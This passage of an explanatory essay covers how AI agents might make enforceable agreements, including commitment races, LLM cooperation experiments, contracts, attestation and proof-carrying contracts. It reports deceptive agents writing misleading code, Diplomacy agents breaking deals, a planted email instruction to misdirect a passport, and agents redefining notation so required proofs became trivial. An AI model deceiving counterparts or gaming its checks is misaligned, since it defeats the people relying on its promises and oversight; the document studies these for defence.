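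The ability to commit thus makes many agreements enforceable, including very unequal ones, but doesn't determine which one the agents adopt. This matters less for a peace clause when mutual restraint is the obvious choice. On the cluster, the companies could already keep to either rule A (long jobs first) or rule B (turns by the hour) once they had agreed on it, and both remain possible with programs that read each other. Shared random numbers would also let the agents follow the same coin toss. But the companies still have to choose among these schedules, and if they use exact-copy programs, they have to choose before writing them.

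Programs designed to accommodate each other can still fail to agree. Suppose the first company prefers rule A and the second prefers rule B. The first company's program adopts B if it can prove that the other will adopt B, and otherwise adopts A. The second company's program adopts A if it can prove that the other will adopt A, and otherwise adopts B. To prove that the second program will adopt B, the first would have to prove that there is no proof that it will itself adopt A. But by a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove that a statement has no proof within that system. The second program has the same difficulty, so the first adopts A, the second adopts B, and the cluster sits idle.

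### Commitment races

In Tennenholtz's model, each side must choose its program before seeing the other's. A company that can commit first gains an advantage. Suppose the first company irreversibly commits its agent to rule A and shows the second company the code. The second company then does better by accepting A than by leaving the cluster idle. Going first gives the first company 4 instead of 2, and the second company 2 instead of 1.

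Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that this can make agents commit too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. If each cluster company commits before seeing what the other has done, the cluster sits idle for as long as the commitments last. The Center on Long-Term Risk raises the same worry about powerful AI systems. Their ability to make credible commitments could help them cooperate, but it could also lock in incompatible demands.

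The race also gives agents a reason not to read one another's programs. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment may have to give way, but if it commits without looking, it may get the terms it prefers. Each agent therefore has an incentive to let the other read its code, so that its commitment has an effect, and to avoid reading the other's code until it has committed.

Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care whether malicious behaviour created their options. An agent with a different policy could remove the advantage of going first. For example, the second company's agent could accept a premature commitment to A only 45% of the time. The first company would then average 1.8, so it would do better to agree to B, which gives it 2.

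This remedy is useful only if the first company knows about the policy before committing. If the first has already committed, the second averages only 0.45. The agents also need similar ideas about which demands to resist. Otherwise they could punish each other for what each considers fair, as the agents in Stastny and colleagues' experiments did.

Another possible remedy is a mandatory waiting period, in which agents would announce their commitments but could withdraw them before a deadline, after seeing what the others had announced. Agents would discover incompatible demands while they could still change them. But each agent might hold out until the deadline, hoping the others would withdraw, and somebody would have to stop agents from secretly binding themselves in the meantime.

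Agents could also commit to renegotiating if their demands clash, as in the programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues describe. This makes a clash less harmful, but each side still has a reason to try to commit to its favourite rule before the other does.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic. It accepts that if both sides committed before looking, each would commit to a severe threat against the other, but argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) could find a way around this. They might well avoid the worst clashes, but greater intelligence wouldn't obviously lead the two cluster agents to the same rule.

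The race may be less urgent for agents that companies can easily retrain or replace, because few of their commitments are irreversible. But their promises to cooperate are also less credible for the same reason.

### Language models that read code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can use code in this way. They first asked models to read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it still scored 84%. Models did worse on programs that involved chance.

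This is a much easier task than predicting what a program will do against another program that is reading it. But the error rate would be tolerable in the data raids if the errors were random. If two agents hold back whenever they judge the other's program to be cooperative, and each judgement has a 12% chance of being wrong, they average about 2.9 each. A program that always raids averages only about 1.5 against such an agent, because the agent usually recognises it. However, the errors wouldn't be random, because a raider would write code designed to look cooperative, much as Binmore expects a rational party to fake the disposition that Gauthier's argument requires.

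Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds. Between games, the agents could read their opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to use deception where it helped.

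The deceptive agents often tried to exploit their opponents and sometimes wrote code meant to mislead them, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs resembling tit for tat. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid, their programs mostly became more complicated.

The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first game and much less after that. The agents still adapted to each other, but mainly by rewriting their programs between games, and the programs increasingly responded to what the opponent had done. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play, which doesn't require programs to read each other.

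The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. This is consistent with the folk theorem, which allows many possible outcomes, although the simulation compared only three types of agent.

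### Cooperation with similar agents

Agents might not need to read each other's code if they know they make similar decisions. An agent deciding whether to raid can then treat its own choice as evidence about the other's. Suppose they make the same choice with probability *s*. An agent that holds back expects a payoff of 3*s*, and one that raids expects *s* + 5(1 − *s*), so holding back is better when *s* is above about 71%.

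This reasoning is controversial. *Evidential decision theory* recommends it. *Causal decision theory* recommends raiding, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium (2022)* connects cooperation based on similarity with program equilibrium. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is the extreme case. A less demanding program could decide whether to cooperate based on a number that measures how similar the two programs are.

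Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models such a number, a score from 0% to 100% for how similar each was to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, and not at all at 100%. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff, so those that cooperated seemed to do so out of self-interest.

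Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas or scientific knowledge. The choice of test made little difference, even when it consisted of random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 seemed to treat the random scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when a random score was 100%. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* accordingly describes this kind of cooperation as potentially "poorly grounded". Another party might be able to exploit such an agent just by showing it a high score.

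Models also tended to overestimate their similarity to others. On a test of difficult expert questions, their answers differed so much that they almost always defected when told the actual rate of agreement. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and rated their similarity, the models achieved about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation. They made these ratings without seeing their own answers, so they may have been reacting to a familiar way of reasoning.

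Even accurate information about similarity wouldn't settle the cluster dispute. If each agent expected the other to copy its choice, the first company's agent would choose A and the second's would choose B, even if both were copies of one model.

### Whether neural networks can be read

Most of the theory assumes programs short enough to compare or analyse, but the agents that companies deploy run on very large neural networks. Cooper and colleagues say that proving things about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. The experiments by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner and by Kundu and colleagues don't show otherwise, because their models read ordinary code, answers and written reasoning instead of a network's internal numbers.

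An exact-copy test can be run without understanding how a network works, since a computer can compare two files of any size. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on the software around the model. Agents with different principals will usually have different instructions, so the test would fail even if they ran the same model. If the comparison left out the instructions, a company could use them to hide an order to raid.

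Simulation also doesn't require understanding the network, but one side has to give the other a working copy of its agent, including private instructions, and revealing those could weaken its bargaining position. The copy might also behave differently from the real agent if it can tell it's being simulated.

Partial information may still be useful. Duclaux and colleagues note that real agents may be able to question another system without seeing inside it, or may know only that it belongs to the same model family. In their model, each program receives probabilities for which program the other side has submitted. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more informative probabilities made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and more common in simulated populations. With no information, the players face the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

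A more practical approach is for the neural network to write a short program that controls the relevant actions, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The other side needs to read only the short program, but it also needs evidence, perhaps from remote attestation, that this program controls the actions. The approach suits terms that are easy to write as code. A schedule such as rule A or rule B takes only a few lines once the companies have agreed on it. A ban on all "damage" is harder to write, because the program would have to recognise harmful acts that nobody had listed in advance.

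## Contracts, mediators and penalties

Agents that can't read each other's code can still make promises they have reason to keep, if outside arrangements make breaking a promise worse for them than keeping it. People use such arrangements when they stay with the same supplier for years, check a seller's ratings, hand a decision to a neutral party or sign a contract with a penalty clause. AI agents can use versions of all four.

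### How each mechanism makes restraint pay

With *repetition*, a raider loses future gains, as in Fearon's model of enforcement. In the earlier example of data raids, each agent gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both raid, while a lone raider gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Suppose that after each round the agents meet again with probability *p*, and that each holds back until the other raids, then raids in every later round. An agent that keeps holding back expects a total of 3 ÷ (1 − *p*). An agent that raids now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. When *p* is 80%, the expected total is 15 for holding back and 9 for raiding.

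*Reputation* does the same for agents that rarely meet twice, because other firms learn of the raid and stop holding back. This requires other agents to punish the raider, but they may prefer not to, because an agent that raids a known raider may look like a raider itself to anyone who sees only its own record. Agents can solve this by also checking whom an agent raided, and treating it as bad only if the victim was in good standing.

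In *mediation*, agents may let a third party choose for them. The mediator publishes in advance what it will do for those who delegate, depending on who else delegates. In the data raids, it could hold back for both firms if both delegate. If only one delegates, it could raid on that firm's behalf. When the other firm delegates, a firm gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. When the other firm acts for itself, delegating has the same result as raiding. A firm therefore never does worse by delegating than by raiding. Tennenholtz's exact-copy program works similarly, but with a mediator the firms only have to understand its plan and trust it to follow that plan.

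*Payments that depend on actions* change the payoffs themselves.

### A contract with a penalty

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies such payments among agents that learn by trial and error. Any agent can refuse to sign. Agents that sign can still act as they like, but the contract moves payoffs between them according to what they do.

Suppose the two firms agree that whichever agent raids owes the other firm 2.5. If both raid, the payments cancel out.

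| | Second firm holds back | Second firm raids |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm holds back** | 3 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| **First firm raids** | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 1 |

Holding back is now better whatever the other firm does. It yields 3 rather than 2.5 if the other firm also holds back, and 2.5 rather than 1 if it does not. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect. Both firms have reason to sign, because each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

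The firms have to commit to the payment beforehand. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast contracts with gifts, which agents choose to give as they go along. Gifts don't change which outcomes are equilibria, since a selfish agent has no reason to pay once the other has acted.

Payments can also support terms that nobody would accept without them. In one test game, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. No selfish agent would promise to clean the river for nothing, but one may agree if the others pay it for each piece of waste it removes. This is a substantive rule because it settles who does the work and at what wage. Agents trained on this game with a method designed for contracts did at least as well in total as agents under a single controller.

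#### Who may make the offer

The division of the gain depends heavily on who proposes the contract. Suppose the first firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the penalty clause in return for a signing fee of 1.9. The second firm would end up with 1.1, still better than the 1 it gets from mutual raiding, so it should sign. The first firm would get 4.9.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which every agent can see the full state of play. If one agent proposes the contract and has enough possible contracts to choose from, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the largest possible total payoff. (An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out.) The proposer keeps the entire gain, and the other agents get what they would have had without a contract.

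If the cluster companies measure their payoffs in money, this result implies that they adopt rule A (long jobs first) whoever makes the offer, because its total payoff is 5 and the total for rule B (turns by the hour) is 4. If the first company makes the offer, it can charge the second 1, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 0. If the second company makes the offer, it can charge the first 4, which leaves the first with 0 and the second with 5. The companies therefore no longer have a reason to argue about the schedule, but they have a stronger one to argue about who makes the offer.

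A peace clause signed beforehand limits what the proposer can take. Without the clause, if failed talks led to open conflict (worth −3 to each company) instead of an idle cluster, the proposer could get 8 and leave the other company with −3.

Letting both sides propose doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the agents' total payoff may then fall short of the maximum, because one agent may act to improve what it would get without a deal before the other makes its offer. They suggest that designers who want fair outcomes limit the size of payments, though this may reduce the total payoff.

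### A theorem that covers every mutual improvement

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a result about all four mechanisms. If every player in a one-shot game strictly prefers some combination of actions to a Nash equilibrium of that game, then mediation or contracts let the players get that combination's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. The same holds for repetition and reputation if another round is likely enough, but for reputation, players must also see their partners' full histories, including whom those partners dealt with.

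The proof gives all the players the same plan:

1. Each plays its part in the preferred combination.
2. If anyone departs from the plan, they all go back to the original equilibrium.

For contracts, every player proposes and signs a contract under which any player that does its part collects a large sum from each of the others. If all players do their part, these payments cancel out. If the players don't adopt the contract, they play the original equilibrium.

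In the data raids, the theorem applies to mutual restraint, since both firms prefer it to mutual raiding. It applies just as well to substantive rules but, like the folk theorem for program games, doesn't choose among them. Suppose the cluster agents can't predict each other and pick rules at random. In the equilibrium where both randomize, the first company's agent picks A two thirds of the time and the second's picks A one third of the time. Their choices clash in five cases out of nine, and the companies average about 1.33 and 0.67. Rule A would give them 4 and 1, and rule B would give them 2 each. Both companies strictly prefer either rule to randomizing, so the theorem covers both rules.

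The option to sign contracts doesn't rule out bad outcomes. Tewolde and colleagues note that in their test games, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject every contract and defect.

### How well language models use the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues then tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played five games in all possible combinations and made over 50,000 decisions. The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points.

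Four of the games are social dilemmas, in which a player does better by leaving cooperation to others. They are the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game with three players, a trust game about an investment, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers undercut each other's prices. The fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there.

Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or a contract. The models then voted on the proposals and played the game with the winning one in place.

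The table gives average scores over the four social dilemmas. A score of 0 corresponds to universal defection and 1 to full cooperation.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.227 | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not tested |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
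| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, only the older GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity. With contracts, the models recovered most of the possible gain. Tewolde suggests that models find contracts and mediation easier to understand. A contract spells out how the incentives have changed, and with a mediator the last decision is only whether to delegate. One good proposal was often enough, because the other models would vote for it. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote.

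#### Why reputation did badly

Reputation did worst, even though online marketplaces depend on it. The models defected in 80% to 100% of cases against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

Average scores fell when the models had information about a partner's earlier partners, although in theory this helps agents distinguish a justified punishment from an unprovoked attack. In the prisoner's dilemma, scores tended to rise when the models saw fewer past rounds or, contrary to theory, had a smaller chance of playing again. In their written reasoning under reputation, the models very often mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions.

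Tewolde cautions that the scores compare particular designs, and that the models had no way to agree on how to interpret a record. A marketplace that told its agents what counts as bad conduct might do much better.

#### The effect of selection

For the last column of the table, the researchers simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually became more common. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, this process eliminated GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated, and made everyone worse off. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the process had the opposite effect, and cooperation became nearly universal.

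This is encouraging, because competition among operators might have the same effect. But scores in the simulation rose because models that handled a mechanism badly became rare, not because any model learned. None of the six models was built to exploit a mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues leave such agents to future work.

#### What the scores leave open

Contracts and mediation also had an advantage over repetition because the researchers supplied perfect enforcement. The software always collected the payments, and the mediator always followed its published plan. Repetition needs no enforcer, so its score of 0.587 is more impressive than it looks.

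The four social dilemmas also have an obvious best outcome that gives every player the same payoff. They test whether agents can keep to a deal that is fair by nearly any standard, so a high score is only weak evidence of how agents would handle normative disagreement.

The individual scores show that contracts can distribute gains unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, which is more than it would get from full cooperation and so comes at the other players' expense. Claude averaged only 0.557, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". In the public goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everybody had defected. This figure varied widely between runs, but it suggests that a group can do well under a contract that one of its members should have refused.

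### Who gains from terms that agents negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* is the closest test of who gains when agents write their own terms. In its benchmark, CT-Bench, two agents cross a board of red and blue tiles. To move onto a tile, an agent must give up a chip of the same colour, but one agent starts with only red chips and the other with only blue, apart from two green chips each for the start and the goal. An agent that reaches the goal in the far corner gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and otherwise it gets nothing.

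On 20 of the 80 boards, both agents can finish alone, and on another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red agent can finish alone but the blue agent can't, so the red agent has a much better disagreement point, like a company that could run its jobs elsewhere if the cluster talks failed.

In the main version of the game, agents can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but these promises aren't binding. Without a contract, they failed about a third of the time. The researchers compared this with three kinds of contract, which agents negotiated before moving:

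- **Tile contract in code.** The agents agree which tiles each will pay for on the other's behalf. A language model turns the agreement into a structured list, both agents approve it, and the software carries out the payments.
- **Tile contract in natural language.** The agents negotiate over the same thing, but the conversation itself is the contract. At every move, a language model acting as judge rereads it and decides whether the move is covered.
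- **Points contract in code.** The agents agree how many of the 20 points for finishing each will hand over to the other.

The table shows averages for six models over all the boards.

| | Share of the highest joint score | Games in which both finish |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% |
| Tile contract in code | 89% | 79% |
| Tile contract in natural language | 75% | 57% |
| Points contract in code | 78% | 62% |

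#### Code against natural language

The judge doesn't seem to have caused the poor result for natural language, since only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved were mistakes. The contracts were also about equally generous. On the boards where each agent needs two chips from the other, both kinds of tile contract covered about 2.6 tiles a game, so the agents usually still had to trade for the rest. They proposed an average of 3.0 further arrangements per game with a contract in code, but only 1.4 with one in natural language. When they declined to trade, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time if it was in natural language and 74% if it was in code.

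The agents apparently treated a vague agreement as if it settled more than it did. A written list made the gaps easier to see. Such a list suits terms that can be itemized, such as a schedule for the cluster, but the researchers warn that precise contracts may work less well where nobody can foresee every outcome.

#### The weaker and the stronger agent

On the unequal boards, tile contracts written in code raised the weaker agent's average score by 68% compared with no contract. The stronger agent's score didn't change significantly.

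The terms help explain this. In 49% of cases on these boards, both agents agreed to pay for the same number of tiles. Such a deal rescues the weak agent, but the strong agent pays for as many tiles as it gets paid for, so it finishes with as many chips as before unless the deal opens a shorter path. The researchers think the models failed to find tile deals that would also benefit the stronger side because finding one requires reasoning about the contract and the new path together.

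Points contracts were much less equal. On 39% of the unequal boards, and 74% among the Qwen models, the contract had only one agent receive points from the other. The red agent, which always opened the negotiations, got about 60% of the points even on boards where neither side had an advantage. This fits the theory that the proposer does better, though agents that could make counteroffers kept far more than the theory predicts for those who can only accept or refuse.

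Whether agents pay in tiles or points affects the terms they agree on as well as the enforcement. Points are easy to divide, so a strong agent can ask for more of them. When agents swap tiles, an even exchange is the obvious deal, much as a ban on all raiding was the obvious rule for Buchanan's islanders.

In a further test with GPT-4.1, the stronger agent secured points contracts worth a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's positions and chips, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. A weak party can therefore get worse terms when the stronger party knows more about its needs.

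Terms that benefited both sides were rare on the unequal boards. Without a contract, no pair of agents both did better than they would have alone. With contracts, 6% to 10% of pairs did. When agents instead swapped chips on the spot, both came out ahead in 20% of games without a contract and 26% with a points contract. Most agents signed contracts anyway, so the even tile deals may partly reflect poor bargaining by the stronger side. A more capable agent in that position might refuse them or demand something in return.

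The experiment has other limits. Each model played only against itself, so the two sides were equally skilled and probably had similar ideas of fairness. Each game had two players, who met only once. The models, which include GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4, are well behind current ones. All except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each kind of contract.

### Peace pacts and joint plans in Diplomacy

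An older experiment compares a peace clause with fuller terms more directly. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe, and none can get far without help from others. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) took agents trained to play without communicating and gave them two ways to make agreements for the next turn.

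In a *peace pact*, two agents promise not to move into each other's territory or help anyone else do so. Each pair of agents has only one possible pact, so there is nothing to bargain over. In a *joint plan*, two agents agree on what each of their units will do. They simulate how the game might continue under various plans and use the Nash formula to look for one that benefits both.

When agreements were binding, agents that could make peace pacts won up to 56% more often than agents that couldn't communicate, and agents that could make joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often. In this game, most of the benefit of agreements came from joint planning rather than from peace alone. The comparison isn't exact, since the two kinds of agents followed different negotiating procedures, and another form of pact might have done better. All the negotiators used the same formula, so they had no normative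 disagreements to resolve. Since only one player can win, their gains came at the expense of players outside the agreements.

The researchers then let agents break agreements. Even simple deviators, which made agreements and broke them when it suited them, won almost three times as often as agents that always kept theirs. The researchers then made the other agents retaliate against any agent that broke an agreement. When most agents retaliated, simple deviators won less often than honest agents.

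Punishment didn't completely solve the problem. A deviator that adapted to a population of punishers learned to break its agreements only very rarely, but still did slightly better than the punishers. Punishing also lowered the punishers' own payoffs, so agents that kept learning would have some reason to stop. Reputation has the same weakness, because every agent would prefer others to do the punishing.

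### Who answers for a breach

A penalty clause is useful only if somebody pays the penalty. In the experiments, the software enforced payment. Outside the experiments, an AI agent is not a legal person and owns nothing, so the other party needs a person or company to sue.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* offers an answer. UNCITRAL is the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model laws that countries can choose to enact. It adopted this one in July 2024, and according to the UN Information Service (2024), the text covers contracts that involve AI, contracts in computer code and transactions between machines. Article 7 of the UNCITRAL text sets out whose action it is when an automated system does something:

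1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, they follow it.
2. Otherwise, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. That person can't escape this merely because the outcome was unexpected.

Suppose the first cluster company's agent signs a contract for rule B and then slips in extra jobs during the second company's hours. Under these rules, the breach counts as the first company's act, even if nobody there wanted or foresaw it. The article leaves the consequences to other law, so a court would still have to decide what the company owes.

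The phrase "the person who uses the system" is less clear when the principal and the operator are different. If a shopper's assistant mistakenly agrees to buy a sofa, the shopper seems to be the user, but a technology company runs the assistant and may have caused the mistake. The parties can deal with this under the first rule, with a compact that makes each operator responsible for its agent, any copies of it and whichever model replaces it.

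Standard terms could save companies from drafting such provisions each time. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of such terms for the European Law Institute, prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

Legal liability can enforce substantive terms as well as a truce if the parties are within a court's reach and the sum is large enough to justify a lawsuit. For sales as small as those in Anthropic's Project Deal, agents would do better to deposit the penalty in advance and have a cheap, trusted way to decide who gets it.

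## Checking that the terms are kept

A deposit deters cheating only if somebody can tell whether an agent cheated. Suppose the cluster companies have agreed on rule B, under which they take turns by the hour. The second company may want to know which software the first company's agent is running, what the agent has done, and what it will do next. Each question needs its own evidence, because approved software can still do something nobody foresaw, and the operator may have replaced an agent that had a clean record.

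### Which software is running

Remote attestation lets a party check the software on a machine it can't visit. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected region of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a process that works roughly like this:

1. The environment computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code and data loaded into it.
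2. The processor signs a report of that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. The other party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it approved.

The result is only as reliable as the hardware, its manufacturer and the list of approved fingerprints. The two companies don't need to use the same chips, since *AI Identity* (2026) describes a protocol that lets environments on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other.

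Attestation is stronger evidence than a digital identity card. As *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

The fingerprint has to cover more than the model, because instructions and tools also affect what an agent does. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes comparing the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the operator's standing instructions with approved versions just before the agent runs. This could help when secret instructions make agents hard to compare. An auditor could read one company's instructions once, and the other company could then confirm, without seeing them, that they hadn't changed. The proposal has so far run only in a simulation. It also doesn't recheck agents in other organisations that later receive the request, so an approved agent might pass work to an unapproved one.

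### What the agent has done

Some newer systems attest conduct as well as software. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), adds the user's input, the user's policy and the result to the signed report, which ties the result to a specific model and agent. AEGIS, from *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. It also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster, which could help detect two agents that each do half of something forbidden. But neither system can attest actions it doesn't observe.

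Predicting future conduct is harder because neural networks are difficult to analyse. An alternative is to block each action until someone has shown that it is allowed.

### A proof before every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, take this approach. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The contract works as follows:

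1. **Checking the environment.** The agency's agent will work inside an *Airlock*, a sealed environment that runs open software. Both sides verify this software by remote attestation, so it doesn't matter who owns the machine.
2. **Signing.** The parties sign a contract in a formal language that a computer can interpret. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It has 30 days.
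3. **Handing over.** The Airlock takes custody of the passport and of the agency's €300 fee, which it holds in escrow.
4. **Acting.** Before each action, such as booking a room, the agent submits a mathematical proof that the action can't break any clause. The Airlock checks the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message.
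5. **Settling.** Once the agent proves that it has a confirmed room for each night and a visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or time runs out, the family gets the €300 back.

The agent has to prove that the clauses hold in every state the action could lead to, starting from every state the agent can't rule out. If the agent wants to book a room for up to *q* euros, the budget part of this comes down to simple arithmetic:

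amount already committed + *q* ≤ 2,000

The agent doesn't need approval for a whole plan. A fixed cap of €600 a night would also protect the budget, but it would forbid spending €900 on the first night and €500 on each of the other two, even though that totals only €1,900. With proofs, the agent can choose any sequence of bookings that stays within the budget.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the contract with a dishonest agent. It tries to book a hotel that pays commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists. It requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same result. Later it reads an email with planted instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that transfer too. It also tries to collect its fee before the visa has arrived, and fails. The Airlock works the same way whether the agent is greedy or has been fooled.

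It does have to be the one that writes the statement to be proved. In a different system, AI agents redefined the notation so that the statement they had to prove became trivially true.

#### What the guarantee covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment until the contract ends, whatever the agent attempts, and that the Airlock pays the fee only if the agent has reached the goal. They checked the mathematics by computer. The guarantee depends on seven assumptions, none of which is about the agent's aims or honesty.

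| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
|---|---|
| The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do | A booking service adds a fee that its description leaves out |
| The Airlock's own routine starts the contract within its terms and keeps it there between actions | The routine begins closing the contract too late to meet the deadline |
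| The Airlock runs as designed | Someone switches the hotel after the Airlock has checked the proof |
| The records match the world | A hotel cancels a room it had confirmed |
| The clauses protect what the parties care about | The flight and the hotel are for different dates |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has its own password for the payment account |

Under the guarantee, an agent that can't find the proofs it needs will do nothing wrong, but it may also get nothing done. Ciliberto and colleagues leave open how often agents could find proofs in time and what resources this would take.

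Their paper covers one agent under one contract. They leave subcontracts and the case of several agents sharing a resource to a second paper, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the whole cluster. Each company could put its agent under a separate contract that let the agent start jobs only during that company's hours. But an Airlock restricts only the agent inside it, so the first company could use another agent outside the Airlock to corrupt the second company's files. To prevent this, the companies would have to close every other route to the cluster.

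### Clauses that no formula captures

No formula can check whether a hotel is pleasant. For clauses that depend on judgments like this, the parties name an *expert* when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt. In the travel contract, the expert rates hotels from photos and reviews, and its verdict counts as true. The Airlock stores the verdict, so the dishonest agent gained nothing by asking twice.

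The record proves which model gave the rating, but not that the hotel is good. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the expert model on borderline and misleading cases before signing, fixing which evidence it sees, and limiting repeated requests. They don't test how well these precautions work.

Choosing the expert can also be a substantive decision. Suppose the cluster companies let a model decide which jobs are urgent enough to interrupt the schedule. The first company would want a model that prioritizes preserving the progress of long jobs, and the second would want one that prioritizes meeting the deadlines of short jobs.

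#### Why contracts have gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that gaps like these are normal. A complete contract would state the consequences of every action in every possible situation. People almost never write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and they can't prove some facts to a court even when both parties can see them.

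Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly interested in people who design AI systems, but they draw on research about contracts between people. In one of their examples, a worker gets paid for each box she carries across a room. A vase later appears in her path, and she walks around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that law and custom add an unwritten term about breakages. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

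Adding a rule about vases wouldn't solve the general problem, because breaking the vase might be right if the boxes held urgent medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult outside norms and institutions to fill gaps as they arise. Two agents would have to consult the same ones, or they might fill a gap differently and accuse each other of a breach. Agents could also overlook the gaps, as they did in the tile game when their contracts were in natural language.

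Parties sometimes leave a contract for a third party to complete later, when that party will have better information. A named expert does part of this job but has a much more limited role than a judge, who can ask what the parties were trying to achieve. The expert in the travel contract only rates hotels.

Some gaps are deliberate. A party that foresees a problem may keep quiet because raising it would reveal private information. If the first cluster company secretly plans an upgrade that will triple its workload, it may prefer a contract with no rule about upgrades.

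Someone also has to decide what happens where a contract has no rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a standard result in economics that the total gain is largest if this authority goes to the party whose decisions outside the contract affect the total most. The other party may dislike that arrangement, so a schedule with many gaps can lead to a dispute about who runs the cluster.

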